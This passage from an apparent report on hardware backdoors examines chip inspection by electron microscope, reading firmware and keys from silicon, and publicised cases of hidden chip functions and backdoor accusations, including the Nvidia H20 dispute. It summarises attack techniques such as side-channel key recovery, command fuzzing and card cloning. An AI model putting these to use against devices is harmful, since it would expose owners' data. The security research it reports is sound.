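To show that an SEM can reveal doping, Sugawara and colleagues examined a 180-nanometre test chip. The chip contained no trojan, but it used the same trick legitimately, to hide a circuit's function from competitors who might copy it. They polished the chip down to the contacts, the small metal plugs that touch the transistors. Differently doped areas looked much the same under an optical microscope, but their contacts differed in brightness in the SEM.

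Some contacts look bright and others dark because of an effect called passive voltage contrast. At suitable settings, the electron beam knocks more electrons out of the surface than it delivers, which leaves the surface positively charged. This charge pulls some of the escaping electrons back, so fewer reach the detector and the spot looks dark. But if a contact leads to a large conducting region, electrons flow in from there and cancel the charge, and the contact looks bright. The doping determines how large this region is, because current flows easily in only one direction across a boundary between the two types of doping.

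Sugawara and colleagues could distinguish all four combinations of doped area and surrounding silicon, which is enough to expose the trojan. But this took about four times the magnification they needed for ordinary wiring, and therefore up to 16 (4 × 4) times as many pictures. In the journal version of their paper, they estimate that an encryption core of about 15,000 gates takes 77 pictures at the lower magnification. At the higher magnification, it could take more than 1,200.

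If the same factor applied to an 800-square-millimetre die, the single-beam microscope would need up to 296 days for this one layer. The 91-beam model would need up to 18 days if it can produce the same contrast, which depends on the beam settings.

The method is less certain to work on current chips. Their transistors are much smaller than those made with the 180-nanometre process, and even in 2015 Dubrova and colleagues judged that finding altered doping in a large modern design would be extremely difficult in practice. DiBattista and colleagues use voltage contrast at 10 nanometres, before the gas removes the transistors. But they use it to locate the wells, the larger doped regions that contain the transistors, and not the small areas that the trojan alters.

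An inspector could start with the random number generator and examine only a few other blocks this closely, such as the circuits that check signatures. This would take a tiny fraction of the time needed for the whole die. It would miss altered doping somewhere unexpected, but the attacker would also have to find a worthwhile target there.

Sugawara and colleagues point out that companies that use doping to hide their circuits from inspection also want inspection to work when they look for trojans. A chip with many cells disguised this way would be much harder to check.

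### Reading firmware from the silicon

A microscope can also recover some of a chip's code. In a mask ROM, a kind of read-only memory, the factory builds every bit into the chip's structure. According to Courbon and colleagues, Kömmerling and Kuhn showed in 1999 that someone can read these bits through a microscope after treating the surface with a suitable chemical.

Reading the bits from microscope images would work even on a backdoored boot ROM that returns false contents to software. Because the factory builds the same bits into every chip, one sample is enough. The inspector still has to work out the order of the bits and then understand the code, which some designers encrypt or scramble.

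Flash memory is harder to read by delayering because it stores bits as electric charge. Ordinary delayering shows the memory transistors but not whether they hold a charge. Courbon and colleagues detected the charge using voltage contrast. They reached the memory from the back of the chip, left the thin oxide beneath the stored charge intact, and imaged the memory with a weak electron beam. In a 0.35-micrometre microcontroller, the ones and zeros differed visibly in brightness. They estimated that the microscope could read the chip's entire 32-kilobyte memory in about eight minutes.

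The method also worked on a 0.21-micrometre smart-card chip. In a third chip, which uses one transistor per bit instead of two, the raw image showed only faint differences. Modern flash is even harder to read, because each cell holds fewer than a thousand electrons, compared with about 100,000 in old designs. The beam also gradually disturbs the charge, so after too many exposures all the cells look alike.

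A technician can copy firmware directly from a separate flash chip, such as a BMC's, without using a microscope. The microscope is useful when the flash memory is built into a chip and can't be read from outside.

Chips also store small amounts of permanent data, such as serial numbers and keys, in antifuses. The manufacturer programs an antifuse by using a high voltage to break through a thin insulating layer. Vendors have marketed antifuse memory as especially secure, and Zonenberg (2025) noted in a talk that all the bits look the same in an ordinary SEM image. But in *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses*, Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues (2025) read the bits by using a focused ion beam to produce voltage contrast.

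An inspector could use this to check a chip's permanent settings, but a thief could also use it to steal a key. If a GPU stored the secret it uses to produce attestation reports in such a memory, someone who destroyed the GPU to read the secret might be able to forge reports in its name.

A microscope can't recover firmware that a chip reloads every time it starts, such as AMD's microcode updates, because that firmware is lost when the power goes off, before anyone opens the package.

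### How many chips to take apart

Delayering destroys the chip, so the owner can only test a sample. How much the sample reveals depends on how the attacker inserted the backdoor.

To check whether someone altered a mask, an inspector needs to take apart only one large AI chip printed from it. Foundries often print several copies of a small chip with each exposure, so an altered mask might affect only one copy in four, for example. But NVIDIA describes Rubin's dies as "reticle limited", which means that each one is about as large as a single exposure allows, so an altered mask would affect every die it prints. The inspector should take one chip from each set of masks, because a foundry may use several sets for the same product.

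Sampling works badly if the attacker replaced only some of the chips, perhaps during packaging or shipping. If a share *p* of the chips is altered, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains none of them is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

If 1% of the chips are altered, a sample of ten will include none of them about 90% of the time (0.99^10). To have a 95% chance of including at least one, the owner needs to sample 299 chips, the smallest *n* for which 0.99^*n* is below 0.05. At an assumed price of $30,000 per accelerator, those chips would cost about $9 million.

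This calculation also assumes that the inspectors always recognise an altered chip. If they recognised only half of them, they would need 598 chips.

Delayering a random sample of chips is an impractical way to find a single altered one. Suppose it is one of 10,000 in a data centre. The chance that the sample contains it equals the share of chips sampled, so a 95% chance would mean destroying 9,500. Non-destructive methods such as infrared imaging make more sense against this attack, even though they show less, because the owner can apply them to many more chips.

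Puschner's co-author told COMPAMED that checking a few chips from a batch could rule out a trojan with high probability. This is true if the mask was altered and the inspection can detect the change, but not if only a few chips were substituted. The researcher also said the work is so expensive that it is worthwhile only when there is already a concrete suspicion.

### What to compare the pictures with

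A company that buys AI accelerators has a more basic problem because it lacks the layout file, which is among a chip designer's most closely guarded secrets. All the detection rates above come from researchers who had the file. Without it, the software can't check whether each cell is in the right place.

An inspector could compare the suspect chip with another of the same model. This could expose a substituted chip, but two chips made from the same altered masks would look identical. The inspector could also compare repeated parts within a single GPU, such as Rubin's 224 streaming multiprocessors, the units that do most of its calculations. As with power measurements, this would miss a trojan present in every copy, and it wouldn't work for circuits that appear only once.

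The remaining option is to reconstruct the circuit from the pictures alone, by tracing every wire through every layer, identifying each cell, and assembling a complete netlist. Specialists can do this for a small chip. A GPU's netlist would be far too long to read, and nothing in it would mark a circuit as unwanted. Large chips contain many legitimate circuits unknown to outsiders, including test structures and features that the maker has switched off.

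In practice, the design firm therefore has to do the inspection itself or give the necessary parts of the layout to a laboratory it trusts. A government with enough influence might persuade a company to do so. Either arrangement protects against a dishonest foundry or a tampered file, but not against the design firm itself, because a chip made from a layout that already contained a backdoor would match that layout.

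## Undocumented functions found in chips already on sale

Researchers have found functions that customers didn't know about in chips already on sale, without using an electron microscope or a layout file. Five well-documented cases involve an FPGA sold to armed forces, a contactless card, a PC processor, a Bluetooth chip and the processors in iPhones. Nobody seriously disputes that the functions exist, but people disagree about why they are there and, in one case, whether the maker had hidden the function.

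### The key to a military-grade FPGA

The American company Actel, later part of Microsemi, launched the ProASIC3 FPGA in 2005. An FPGA's configuration is the customer's circuit design, which may be a trade or military secret. ProASIC3 stores it in flash memory inside the chip, and Actel said in its documentation that nobody could read it back through the JTAG debugging port or by any other method. Skorobogatov and Woods chose to study the chip in *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip* (2012) because of this reputation for security.

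The researchers started with Actel's free design software, which writes programming files containing some of the chip's JTAG commands. They then tried the remaining command values and measured the length of the data register each one selected. A register longer than one bit meant the chip did something with the command. Many such commands did not appear in the programming files, and one required a 128-bit key.

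A 128-bit key is too long to guess outright, but a chip's power draw can reveal when part of a guess is right. ProASIC3 hides this signal so well that Skorobogatov and Woods estimated ordinary equipment would need about 2,000 years to recover the key. They recovered it in about a day with a patented technique that analyses a band of frequencies 20 kilohertz wide instead of 200 megahertz. That change alone reduces electronic noise by a factor of 100, because noise grows with the square root of the bandwidth. Their term "silicon scanning" refers to trying commands and measuring power, not to imaging.

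With the key, the researchers could reprogram protected memory, change the chip's low-level settings and read out the customer's design. The chip scrambles the design data, but they report that a simple brute-force attack can undo this. They also recovered a design from an erased chip, because traces of the old data remained in the flash cells. The undocumented function is part of the silicon, so Microsemi could not remove it from chips it had already sold.

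Microsemi at first said it could not "confirm or deny" the claims, according to Scientific American's *A Hacker-Ready Chip*. It later denied having designed any backdoor into its chips. According to eeNews Europe's *Microsemi tackles FPGA security worries*, the company described the function as an internal test facility that was disabled in all shipped chips and could be entered only with the customer's own passcode. The researchers answered that the passcode protects the function only if the customer also programs a special fuse, which Actel and Microsemi had not told customers about. They added that their technique could recover the passcode within hours anyway, according to Computerwoche's *Microsemi denies existence of backdoor in its chips, researchers disagree*. Microsemi said it couldn't check this claim without the researchers' equipment.

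Many news reports blamed China. An early text had become public by accident. *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips* (Schneier, 2012) quotes its description of an American military chip, manufactured in China, with a backdoor "inserted by the manufacturer". Readers could easily take "the manufacturer" to mean a Chinese factory. In *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research*, Skorobogatov insists that the researchers never accused China. He also says Microsemi reviewed the findings with them and confirmed that the function was the factory test interface.

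The best evidence that someone built the function on purpose comes from Actel's design software, which contains files that refer to it. Actel's own engineers evidently knew about the function, so a foundry is unlikely to have added it. Skorobogatov and Woods call the backdoor "deliberately inserted", which is fair if they mean that it was no accident, but they have no evidence that it had a covert purpose, such as spying on Actel's customers. Woods's company, Quo Vadis Labs, also owned the patented technique and was seeking funding to test more chips, so it stood to benefit from a dramatic interpretation of the finding.

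### One key for a whole line of cards

MIFARE Classic is a type of contactless card developed by the Dutch chipmaker NXP. Researchers broke its security in 2008, but many organisations still use it because replacing their systems is expensive. The Chinese firm Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics sells compatible chips without a licence from NXP. In 2020 it released the FM11RF08S, which withstood every known attack that requires only the card.

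In *MIFARE Classic*, Teuwen (2024) describes finding a hidden login on this chip by fuzzing, which means sending a device many unusual inputs and looking for unexpected reactions. The customer chooses two keys for each sector of the card's memory, and a reader starts a login with a different command for each key. Teuwen tried all the other possible commands too and found that 16 commands in total, instead of two, started a login. The customer's keys failed with eight of the 16, so those eight had to be using another key.

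He guessed that this key was the same throughout the card. He had just developed an attack that works on repeated keys, and it recovered the key in two minutes. The key worked in every sector of every FM11RF08S he could test.

Anyone with the key can read all the customer's data on the card, even parts the customer has made unreadable. Teuwen found no way to write data with it. An attacker can't read the customer's own keys directly with it, but can learn enough about the login process to crack them easily. In his tests, recovering all of a card's keys took about 17 minutes when all 32 were different and 40 seconds when some were reused. An attacker could then clone the card. Quarkslab (2024), the security firm where Teuwen works, says it found Fudan's cards in hotels across the US, Europe and India.

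The command has its own secret key, so it was almost certainly added deliberately. Its purpose is unknown, and Quarkslab's summary of the work gives no explanation from Fudan.

The function's history makes its purpose harder to determine. Fudan's earlier cards, on sale since at least 2007, have the same hidden login with a different key. Teuwen found that older key on NXP cards made between about 1998 and 2001, and on cards from the German firm Infineon. This suggests that the function began as a test feature in an early design and that Fudan copied it, perhaps without a purpose of its own. But copying doesn't explain why the FM11RF08S has a new key. Fudan advertised that card as harder to crack, and it seems to have kept the hidden login but changed the key when it fixed the old weaknesses. It may have wanted to keep a way to test cards or to gain access to them.

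### A privilege bypass that was in the datasheet

The VIA C3 is an old low-power PC processor used in kiosks, cash machines and medical equipment. In *GOD MODE unlocked*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Domas (2018) presented a "hardware backdoor" in the C3 that lets an ordinary program take over the operating system.

Domas couldn't find a developer manual, so he worked from patents. One mentioned undocumented control registers that could bypass a processor's security, and another described a second, hidden set of instructions. He looked for these on a C3 in several steps:

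- By trying every possible address, he found that the processor had 1,300 control registers.
- He timed how long each one took to read. Registers with similar jobs take similar times, and only 43 stood out as unique.
- The 43 registers contain 2,752 bits, and changing the wrong one crashes the machine. A second computer therefore changed them one at a time and used a relay on the power switch to restart the C3 after each crash. This took about a week.
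- With all the harmless bits switched on, a program that searches for undocumented instructions found exactly one. It starts the hidden instruction set.

To learn what the hidden instructions did, Domas then ran random ones on seven machines for three weeks and recorded the effects in 15 gigabytes of logs. He used the results to write a short program that gave an ordinary user root access.

On most C3 processors, the operating system first has to switch the function on, so an attacker would already need control of the machine. But Domas reports that one version, the Samuel 2, had it on by default, so any program could take over the machine at any time.

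VIA had already disclosed the function. The datasheet for the version that Domas tested, VIA (2004), names the control bit, explains how to start the "alternate instruction set", and says that programs can use it to bypass memory checks at any privilege level. It describes the purpose as "testing, debug, and special application usage". A datasheet for a related processor, VIA (2002), published 16 years before the talk, contains the same passage.

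Critics therefore called the feature fully documented, according to Computing's *Security researcher claims Via C3 x86 CPUs contain hidden 'God mode'*. That is an overstatement, because VIA described the individual instructions only to customers who could justify a need for them. Its datasheets also list the bit as off by default, with a warning that factory settings may vary. But the function was not secret, so it doesn't meet this report's definition of a backdoor. Domas himself concluded that it was probably a useful feature for VIA's customers. His search method is still valuable, because it worked without the datasheet.

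### Debug commands in a Bluetooth chip

The ESP32 is a cheap chip with Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, made by the Shanghai firm Espressif and used in more than a billion devices, from light bulbs to door locks. In March 2025 the Spanish security firm Tarlogic announced that it had found a "backdoor" in the chip. Its researchers had written their own Bluetooth driver that accessed the hardware directly, and had discovered 29 commands that Espressif had not documented. These commands could read and change the chip's memory, make the chip impersonate another Bluetooth device, and send low-level radio messages that normal software can't.

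Bluetooth hardware takes such commands only from the software that controls it, which runs on the same chip or on a connected computer. A stranger can't use them over the air, although the word "backdoor" suggested otherwise. An attacker who can send them has usually taken over the device already, and could then use them to hide in the chip or attack other devices nearby.

Within days Tarlogic reworded its announcement to call the commands a "hidden feature". The correction was right, and Tarlogic deserves some credit for making it quickly, but the first version had already spread worldwide. Espressif said that the commands were for internal testing and that nobody could trigger them by Bluetooth, by radio or over the internet. It still promised a software update to remove access to them.

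### Registers that only the attackers knew

Kaspersky discovered the Apple function because attackers used it against the company's staff. In a spying campaign that Kaspersky calls Operation Triangulation, they infected its researchers' iPhones through invisible iMessages. Kaspersky analysts Larin, Bezvershenko and Kucherin (2023) reconstructed the attack, which combined four previously unknown flaws.

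The first flaws gave the attackers access to the phone's memory. But recent iPhones have hardware that protects the most sensitive parts of the operating system's memory, even from someone who can write everywhere else. The attackers got past this protection by writing to a group of undocumented hardware registers. They supplied the data, a destination address and a short code calculated from the data, and the chip wrote the data into the protected memory.

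Larin found no mention of these registers in Apple's hardware descriptions, published source code or firmware. Their addresses were close to those of the GPU's coprocessor, a small controller that helps run the graphics hardware. When he tried to access the registers, the coprocessor crashed with an error message, which confirmed that the registers belonged to it. The attack worked on five generations of iPhone chips, from the A12 to the A16, and Larin found the same function in the M1 chip used in Macs. This case is the closest of the five to an AI accelerator because it involves a GPU's own controller.

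Larin and colleagues guessed that the function was for debugging or factory testing, or that Apple had included it by mistake. At first they thought the short code was a crude password. In January 2024 they added that the hardware hacker Hector Martin had recognised it as an error-correcting code, which suggests that the registers give engineers direct access to the cache.

Martin's finding is moderately good evidence against a purpose-built backdoor. Error correction doesn't keep anyone out, and a designer who wanted to reserve the function for a spy agency could have required a proper secret key. But the finding doesn't explain how the attackers learned the registers' addresses, the order in which to use them, and the table for calculating the code. Larin and colleagues call this a mystery. The attackers could have learned these details through a great deal of experimenting, from a leak,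 or from someone at Apple or a supplier.

Apple fixed the problem with a software update that stops programs from reaching the registers. The update labels other protected hardware with meaningful names, but Apple disguised the labels for these registers. iPads, Apple TVs and Apple Watches also contained the function, according to a news article reproduced on cur.at. Apple declined to comment for the article.

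### Telling a debug feature from a backdoor

| Chip | How researchers found the function | What it allowed | Maker's position | Was it deliberate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProASIC3 | Trying JTAG commands, measuring power | Changing protected settings, getting at the customer's design | Factory test facility, disabled in shipped chips | Yes, but no covert purpose shown |
| Fudan FM11RF08S | Fuzzing | Reading all data, cracking the customer's keys | None reported by Quarkslab | Almost certainly, for an unknown purpose |
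| VIA C3 | Patents, timing and fuzzing | Full control from an ordinary program | Test and debug feature, disclosed in datasheets | Yes, and not secret |
| ESP32 | A new Bluetooth driver | Access to memory, for software already in control | Debug commands for internal testing | Yes, but no covert purpose shown |
| Apple A12 to A16 | Analysing an attack | Writing to protected memory | Fixed it without explanation | Unknown |

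When a finished chip fails, engineers need a way around its protections so they can read its memory and change its settings to find out why. A test mode that bypasses security can therefore consist of exactly the same gates as a backdoor, and no one could tell the two apart even from a perfect picture of the circuit.

Skorobogatov and Woods call an undocumented function a backdoor only if it gives access to the customer's protected data when such access is supposed to be impossible. They therefore do not count some of ProASIC3's other hidden commands, which only adjust internal registers. This test sensibly separates the Fudan key, which gives access to data the customer has locked, from the ESP32 commands, which mostly give an intruder more ways to use a device they already control. But the test does not depend on the designers' intent, so Apple's registers would count as a backdoor even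 if an engineer forgot to disable them.

The remaining clues are about how the maker behaved. VIA's published description counts heavily in its favour, because a firm that wanted to spy on customers would be unlikely to publish instructions. A secret key is more ambiguous, since a maker might lock a test mode to keep strangers out, as Microsemi's account implies, or to keep a backdoor for itself. Using one key for the whole production run is convenient for a factory, but a single leak then exposes every card, so Fudan was at least careless. None of these investigations had the internal documents or testimony that could settle the question of intent.

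Without such evidence, people tend to judge by what they already believe about the maker. iTnews' *"Forgotten" debugging registers enabled Triangulation exploit against iPhones* gives the innocent explanation in its headline, while some commenters on Kaspersky's post were sure that Apple had worked with the US National Security Agency. One of them said that the same discovery in a Huawei or Xiaomi phone would be called a Chinese backdoor. That is probably true, since in 2012 the press reported an American company's test interface as a Chinese plot.

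The maker's intent matters less to a chip's owner than whether someone else can use the function. The people whose phones were infected were no safer even if Apple's registers were left over from testing. Intent still matters for deciding whether to trust the maker again, and for the accusations governments make against foreign chip companies.

### What these searches would miss

Delayering would probably have missed all five functions, because they appear to come from the makers' own designs and so would match the layout. Probing the chip's interfaces worked better because it shows what the chip does, and it requires no secret files from the maker. The equipment was also cheap. Teuwen used a standard hobbyist card reader, and Domas used a handful of old computers.

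A large buyer of AI accelerators could try the same approach by sending undefined commands to a few GPUs and restarting them automatically when they crash. The search would be incomplete, because some registers are probably accessible only to the GPU's internal controllers, which run firmware signed by Nvidia. It would also be slow, since Domas had to sort through 1,300 control registers on one simple processor and a modern GPU has many more places to look.

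Fuzzing is also more likely to find functions that were badly hidden. ProASIC3's locked command selected a longer register than an unused command would, and Fudan's card began a login when it should have refused. A careful designer could make a locked command react exactly like a nonexistent one until it receives the right key, so fuzzing would find it only by guessing the key. A trojan like A2 is even harder to find this way, because a series of ordinary divisions triggers it and it has no extra command to discover.

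Luck played a large part in the discovery of Apple's registers. No program that Larin examined used them, and he learned of them only because the attackers targeted a security company. If the attackers had picked less expert victims, they might still be using the function today.

Even the functions that researchers found had stayed hidden for years. ProASIC3 had been on sale for seven years when Skorobogatov and Woods published their paper. When researchers disclosed the functions in the other chips, the ESP32 had been on sale for more than eight years and Fudan's older cards for at least 17.

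We can't use these cases to estimate how many similar functions remain undiscovered without knowing what share of such functions researchers find. Five known cases would suggest a total of five or six if researchers find nine in ten, but about 500 if they find one in a hundred. Nobody has measured this rate for commercial chips. To do so, a maker would have to plant functions in its products and count how many outsiders discovered, much as the red team did with altered layouts. Researchers also seldom publish which chips they searched without finding anything.

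## Accusations against server and AI chip makers, and the evidence offered

In the cases above, researchers had found a working function but could only guess at its purpose. Public accusers tend to say what a backdoor is for, such as spying for China or disabling a rival's data centres, but they rarely provide a chip, firmware or a command that others can test.

### Spy chips on Supermicro boards

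In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese military agents had pressured subcontractors' factories in China into putting spy chips on server boards made for Supermicro. According to the article, the chips were not much bigger than a grain of rice and had reached almost 30 companies, and Apple and Amazon had supposedly discovered theirs in 2015. Each chip was reportedly connected to the server's BMC, which would have let it fetch more code from the internet and prepare the operating system to accept it.

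Such an attack is feasible. In December 2018 the security researcher Trammell Hudson demonstrated a small implant on a Supermicro board that changed the BMC's firmware as the controller read it from flash memory. In 2019 another researcher, Monta Elkins, soldered a tiny chip onto the board of a Cisco firewall and used it to take control of the device. His equipment cost less than $200. Neither experiment is evidence that anyone attacked Supermicro's customers this way.

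Bloomberg's evidence was testimony from 17 unnamed people. It published no photograph of a real implant, no X-ray of a board and no code. Joe Fitzpatrick, a hardware-security trainer and one of the few experts quoted by name, later said that the details closely matched hypothetical attacks he had described to the reporter. The chip in the article's pictures also looked like an ordinary component that he had sent as an example.

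Apple, Amazon and Supermicro all denied the story. They had a commercial reason to do so, but their denials were specific, and Apple repeated its own in a letter to Congress, where a lie could have had legal consequences. Apple suggested that the reporters had confused the alleged attack with a 2016 incident in which it found an infected driver on one Supermicro server. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies. Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency (NSA), said he had looked for confirmation and found none. In December 2018 Supermicro announced that an outside firm had tested current and older boards, including types sold to Apple and Amazon, and found no malicious hardware.

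In February 2021, Bloomberg published a longer article on the subject, drawing on more than 50 sources. It reported that the Pentagon had found servers sending data to China in 2010 because of code hidden in their boot firmware, that Intel had traced a 2014 intrusion to a Supermicro update site, and that the FBI had warned companies about added chips. Supermicro called the article a mishmash of inaccurate allegations. The Intel episode is the best supported of the three because Intel confirmed that it had dealt with an incident, but that incident involved an infected download, not a chip. Bloomberg again produced no specimen of an added chip.

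Nobody has published a specimen of the implants in the eight years since Bloomberg's October 2018 report. This matters more than it would for a trojan inside a chip, because an extra component on a board is far easier to find than a swapped cell among billions. Supermicro's boards are also common, and their owners had a strong reason to inspect them after the report. Bloomberg wrote that some implants were hidden between the layers of the board, but an ordinary industrial X-ray machine could show those. The lack of a specimen is strong evidence against a campaign on the scale Bloomberg described, but weaker evidence against a handful of altered boards sent to chosen targets, since investigators could have kept those secret.

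### Equipment that the NSA intercepted in transit

The best-documented tampering with equipment on its way to customers was by the US National Security Agency (NSA). In 2013 and 2014, journalists published internal NSA documents, many of them leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden. In a June 2010 newsletter, an NSA manager described how staff intercepted servers and routers in the post, took them to a secret location, installed implants and sent them on to the buyer. A photograph shows people opening a Cisco box. In one example, an implant in equipment meant for Syria's state telecoms company contacted the NSA months after delivery.

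A separate NSA catalogue, which Der Spiegel published in December 2013, lists implants that hide code in the boot firmware of Dell and HP servers, and a small hardware implant that adds circuitry to the board of Dell PowerEdge servers. None of these required the manufacturer's help or a change to a processor's silicon.

This evidence is also incomplete, because nobody appears to have publicly presented an intercepted device with its implant. But the newsletter's author was describing the agency's own work to colleagues, in a document never meant for the public, whereas Bloomberg's sources were describing someone else's operation to a reporter. Cisco took the documents seriously. Its chief executive complained to President Obama, and the company later offered to ship equipment for sensitive customers to unrelated addresses so that an interceptor would not know which boxes to open.

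### The Syrian radar

On 6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft bombed a suspected nuclear reactor in Syria, and Syria's air-defence radar gave no effective warning. In 2008, IEEE Spectrum magazine reported that some people suspected that the radar's commercial processors contained a "kill switch", a function that disables a device on command. An unnamed American defence contractor told the magazine that a European chipmaker had built such switches into its products.

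The story that a hardware kill switch disabled the radar is only a rumour, though it is often retold as the first use of such a switch in war. Nobody has publicly produced a processor from the radar or named the chipmaker. Jamming or an attack on the radar network would also explain the failure, and Aviation Week reported at the time that Israel had probably used electronic attack.

### China summons Nvidia over the H20

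The dispute over Nvidia's H20 has had far larger commercial consequences. Nvidia designed this weaker AI accelerator for China in late 2023 to comply with American export controls. 德正 (2025) reported for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle that the H20 has 15% to 30% of the H100's performance and accounted for 80% of Nvidia's revenue in China. The Trump administration stopped sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in July.

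On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in its H20 chip. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the CAC said Nvidia's chips had been "exposed" as having serious security problems. It cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, and said unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technologies for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely were already mature. The CAC did not identify a circuit, firmware version or incident. It asked Nvidia to supply "relevant proof materials", according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025).

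Under China's Cybersecurity Law, officials can summon a company when they discover significant security risks. Such a summons isn't a penalty or a finding. Geopolitechs contrasts a summons with a formal cybersecurity review, such as the one the American memory maker Micron failed in May 2023. After that review, operators of critical infrastructure had to stop buying Micron's products. The CAC didn't publish technical details in that case either.

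Chinese state media then went further than the regulator. People's Daily demanded "convincing security proofs" from Nvidia. Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, wrote that Nvidia's chips could be shut down remotely through a hardware backdoor, according to The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*. ChinaTalk's *H20 Hate From Official China* notes that Yuyuan Tantian's article also called the H20 inefficient and too weak to train the largest models. Neither complaint is evidence of a backdoor.

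On 8 August an outlet tied to the regulator published what MLex (2025) calls a technical analysis. It covered potential risks, including surveillance, data theft and interference with AI development, and proposed stronger checks on imported chips and firmware. Such a list of risks is useful for planning an inspection, but it is not an inspection finding.

### The case for China's suspicion

The CAC had good reason to ask. In May 2025, Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat and former particle physicist, told Reuters he was preparing a bill to track chips after their sale and prevent them from starting if they weren't properly licensed. He said Nvidia's chips already had much of the technology needed for tracking, and independent experts consulted by Reuters agreed. The CAC did not name its experts, but Foster's plan closely matches its complaint.

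In the same month, members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips. According to a news report quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*, the bill left open the possibility of further measures, including remote kill switches. A week before the summons, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended exploring "new and existing location verification features". The word "existing" suggests that officials thought the chips already had some of the necessary technology.

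Nvidia signs its GPUs' firmware, so an American law or secret order could presumably make it disable or track chips in China through an ordinary update, even without a special hidden circuit. According to ChinaTalk, Yuyuan Tantian also warned that updates could contain secret vulnerabilities. A data centre could protect itself by refusing updates and keeping its GPUs off the internet, but it would then miss security fixes.

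Two weeks after the summons, Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. The servers came from Dell and Supermicro and contained chips from Nvidia and AMD. Investigators usually hid the trackers in the packaging, but in at least one case they also put them inside the servers. They tracked particular shipments under investigation and did not change the chips themselves.

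None of this shows that the H20 had a tracker or kill switch, because a technology can be mature without being installed. The proposals are slight evidence against a tracker, since lawmakers would have less reason to demand location checks if Nvidia's chips already reported their location to Washington. Investigators would also have had less reason to hide trackers in boxes. But neither the proposals nor the hidden trackers would have revealed a secret kill switch that the government was saving for a war.

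### Nvidia's case against any secret access

On the evening of the summons, Nvidia told a Chinese newspaper that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely. In August, its chief security officer, David Reber, made the company's case to Washington as much as to Beijing in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, arguing that GPUs do not and should not have kill switches.

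Reber mainly argues that nobody can reserve a secret way in for the right people. Hospitals, air-traffic systems and data centres all use Nvidia's GPUs, so anyone who discovered a universal kill switch could disable them all. The spyware attackers who used undocumented registers in iPhones, for example, exploited access that outsiders were never supposed to know about. Even access that a customer knows about can be misused. In 2004 and 2005, intruders used the built-in police wiretapping functions of Vodafone Greece's telephone exchanges to listen to more than 100 phones, including the prime minister's.

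Reber cites the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 with a way for officials to recover the keys. The chip supports only part of his argument. Its best-known flaw, which the cryptographer Matt Blaze published in 1994, let users encrypt their messages while defeating the government's access, but it did not let a stranger read them. The chip is better evidence for Reber's other point, that customers avoid a product when they know a government can access it.

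Nvidia also had a commercial reason not to put backdoors in its chips. It had just regained the right to sell the H20, and published proof of one backdoor could have ended its business in China and damaged it elsewhere. This makes a deliberate backdoor less likely, but Nvidia would have the same reason to deny one if it existed, and a government could order a company to accept the risk. Nvidia's public statement is clear enough that a later discovery could prove it false, but it includes nothing that outsiders can inspect.

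### After the summons

By 12 August, Chinese authorities had sent companies notices discouraging them from using the H20, especially for government or national-security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). On 22 August, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that China had asked about backdoors and that the company had made clear there were none. In September, the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told large technology firms to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D. The newspaper linked the order to the regulator's view that Chinese chips had caught up with the models Nvidia was allowed to sell in China.

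China relaxed its policy when a better chip was on offer. In January 2026, Reuters reported, according to the Washington Examiner, that China had allowed three of its largest technology companies to buy the H200, which is much faster than the H20. Nvidia makes both chips and signs their firmware. If officials had found a working kill switch in the H20, approving the H200 would be a strange decision, unless Nvidia had somehow satisfied them that it was different. The simpler explanation is that industrial policy and demand for computing power mattered at least as much as concern about backdoors.

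As of December 2026, no Chinese agency or laboratory is known to have published an image of a suspicious circuit in an H20, a malicious piece of its firmware, or a command that shuts it down. Chinese laboratories can buy the chip and take it apart, and a proven backdoor would help Beijing in its dispute with Washington, so the lack of published proof is some evidence against a backdoor. It is weaker evidence than the missing Supermicro implant, because a hidden circuit is much harder to find than an implant, and an intelligence agency that found such a circuit might prefer to study it quietly.

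### How a chip could prove where it is

The American proposals that worried China are now close to becoming law. The leading method for implementing them only measures how long a chip takes to respond to a message, so they don't require a kill switch.

A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its secret key and returns, as it does for attestation. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres per second, so the chip can be no further away than

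distance = 200,000 km/s × round-trip time ÷ 2

If the answer takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. A chip smuggled from Singapore to Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would need at least 38 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. The smuggler can delay the answer but can't make it arrive sooner.

The method has gaps. A slow response may only mean that the signal took an indirect route. A chip that is switched off or kept offline doesn't respond, so the inspector learns that it is missing but not where it went. A smuggler who extracted the chip's secret key could leave a computer in Singapore to respond in its place. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, still rates this as the best approach when combined with physical inspections. It concludes that the checks would produce useful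 leads at a feasible cost, but that their shortcomings have received too little attention.

The bill has always allowed less technical methods too. The US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), from July, accepted on-site audits and certificates from American companies as well as checks by a landmark server using software or firmware. An August amendment (US House of Representatives, 2025) would have required, within a year of the law's passage, a location-checking mechanism before export.

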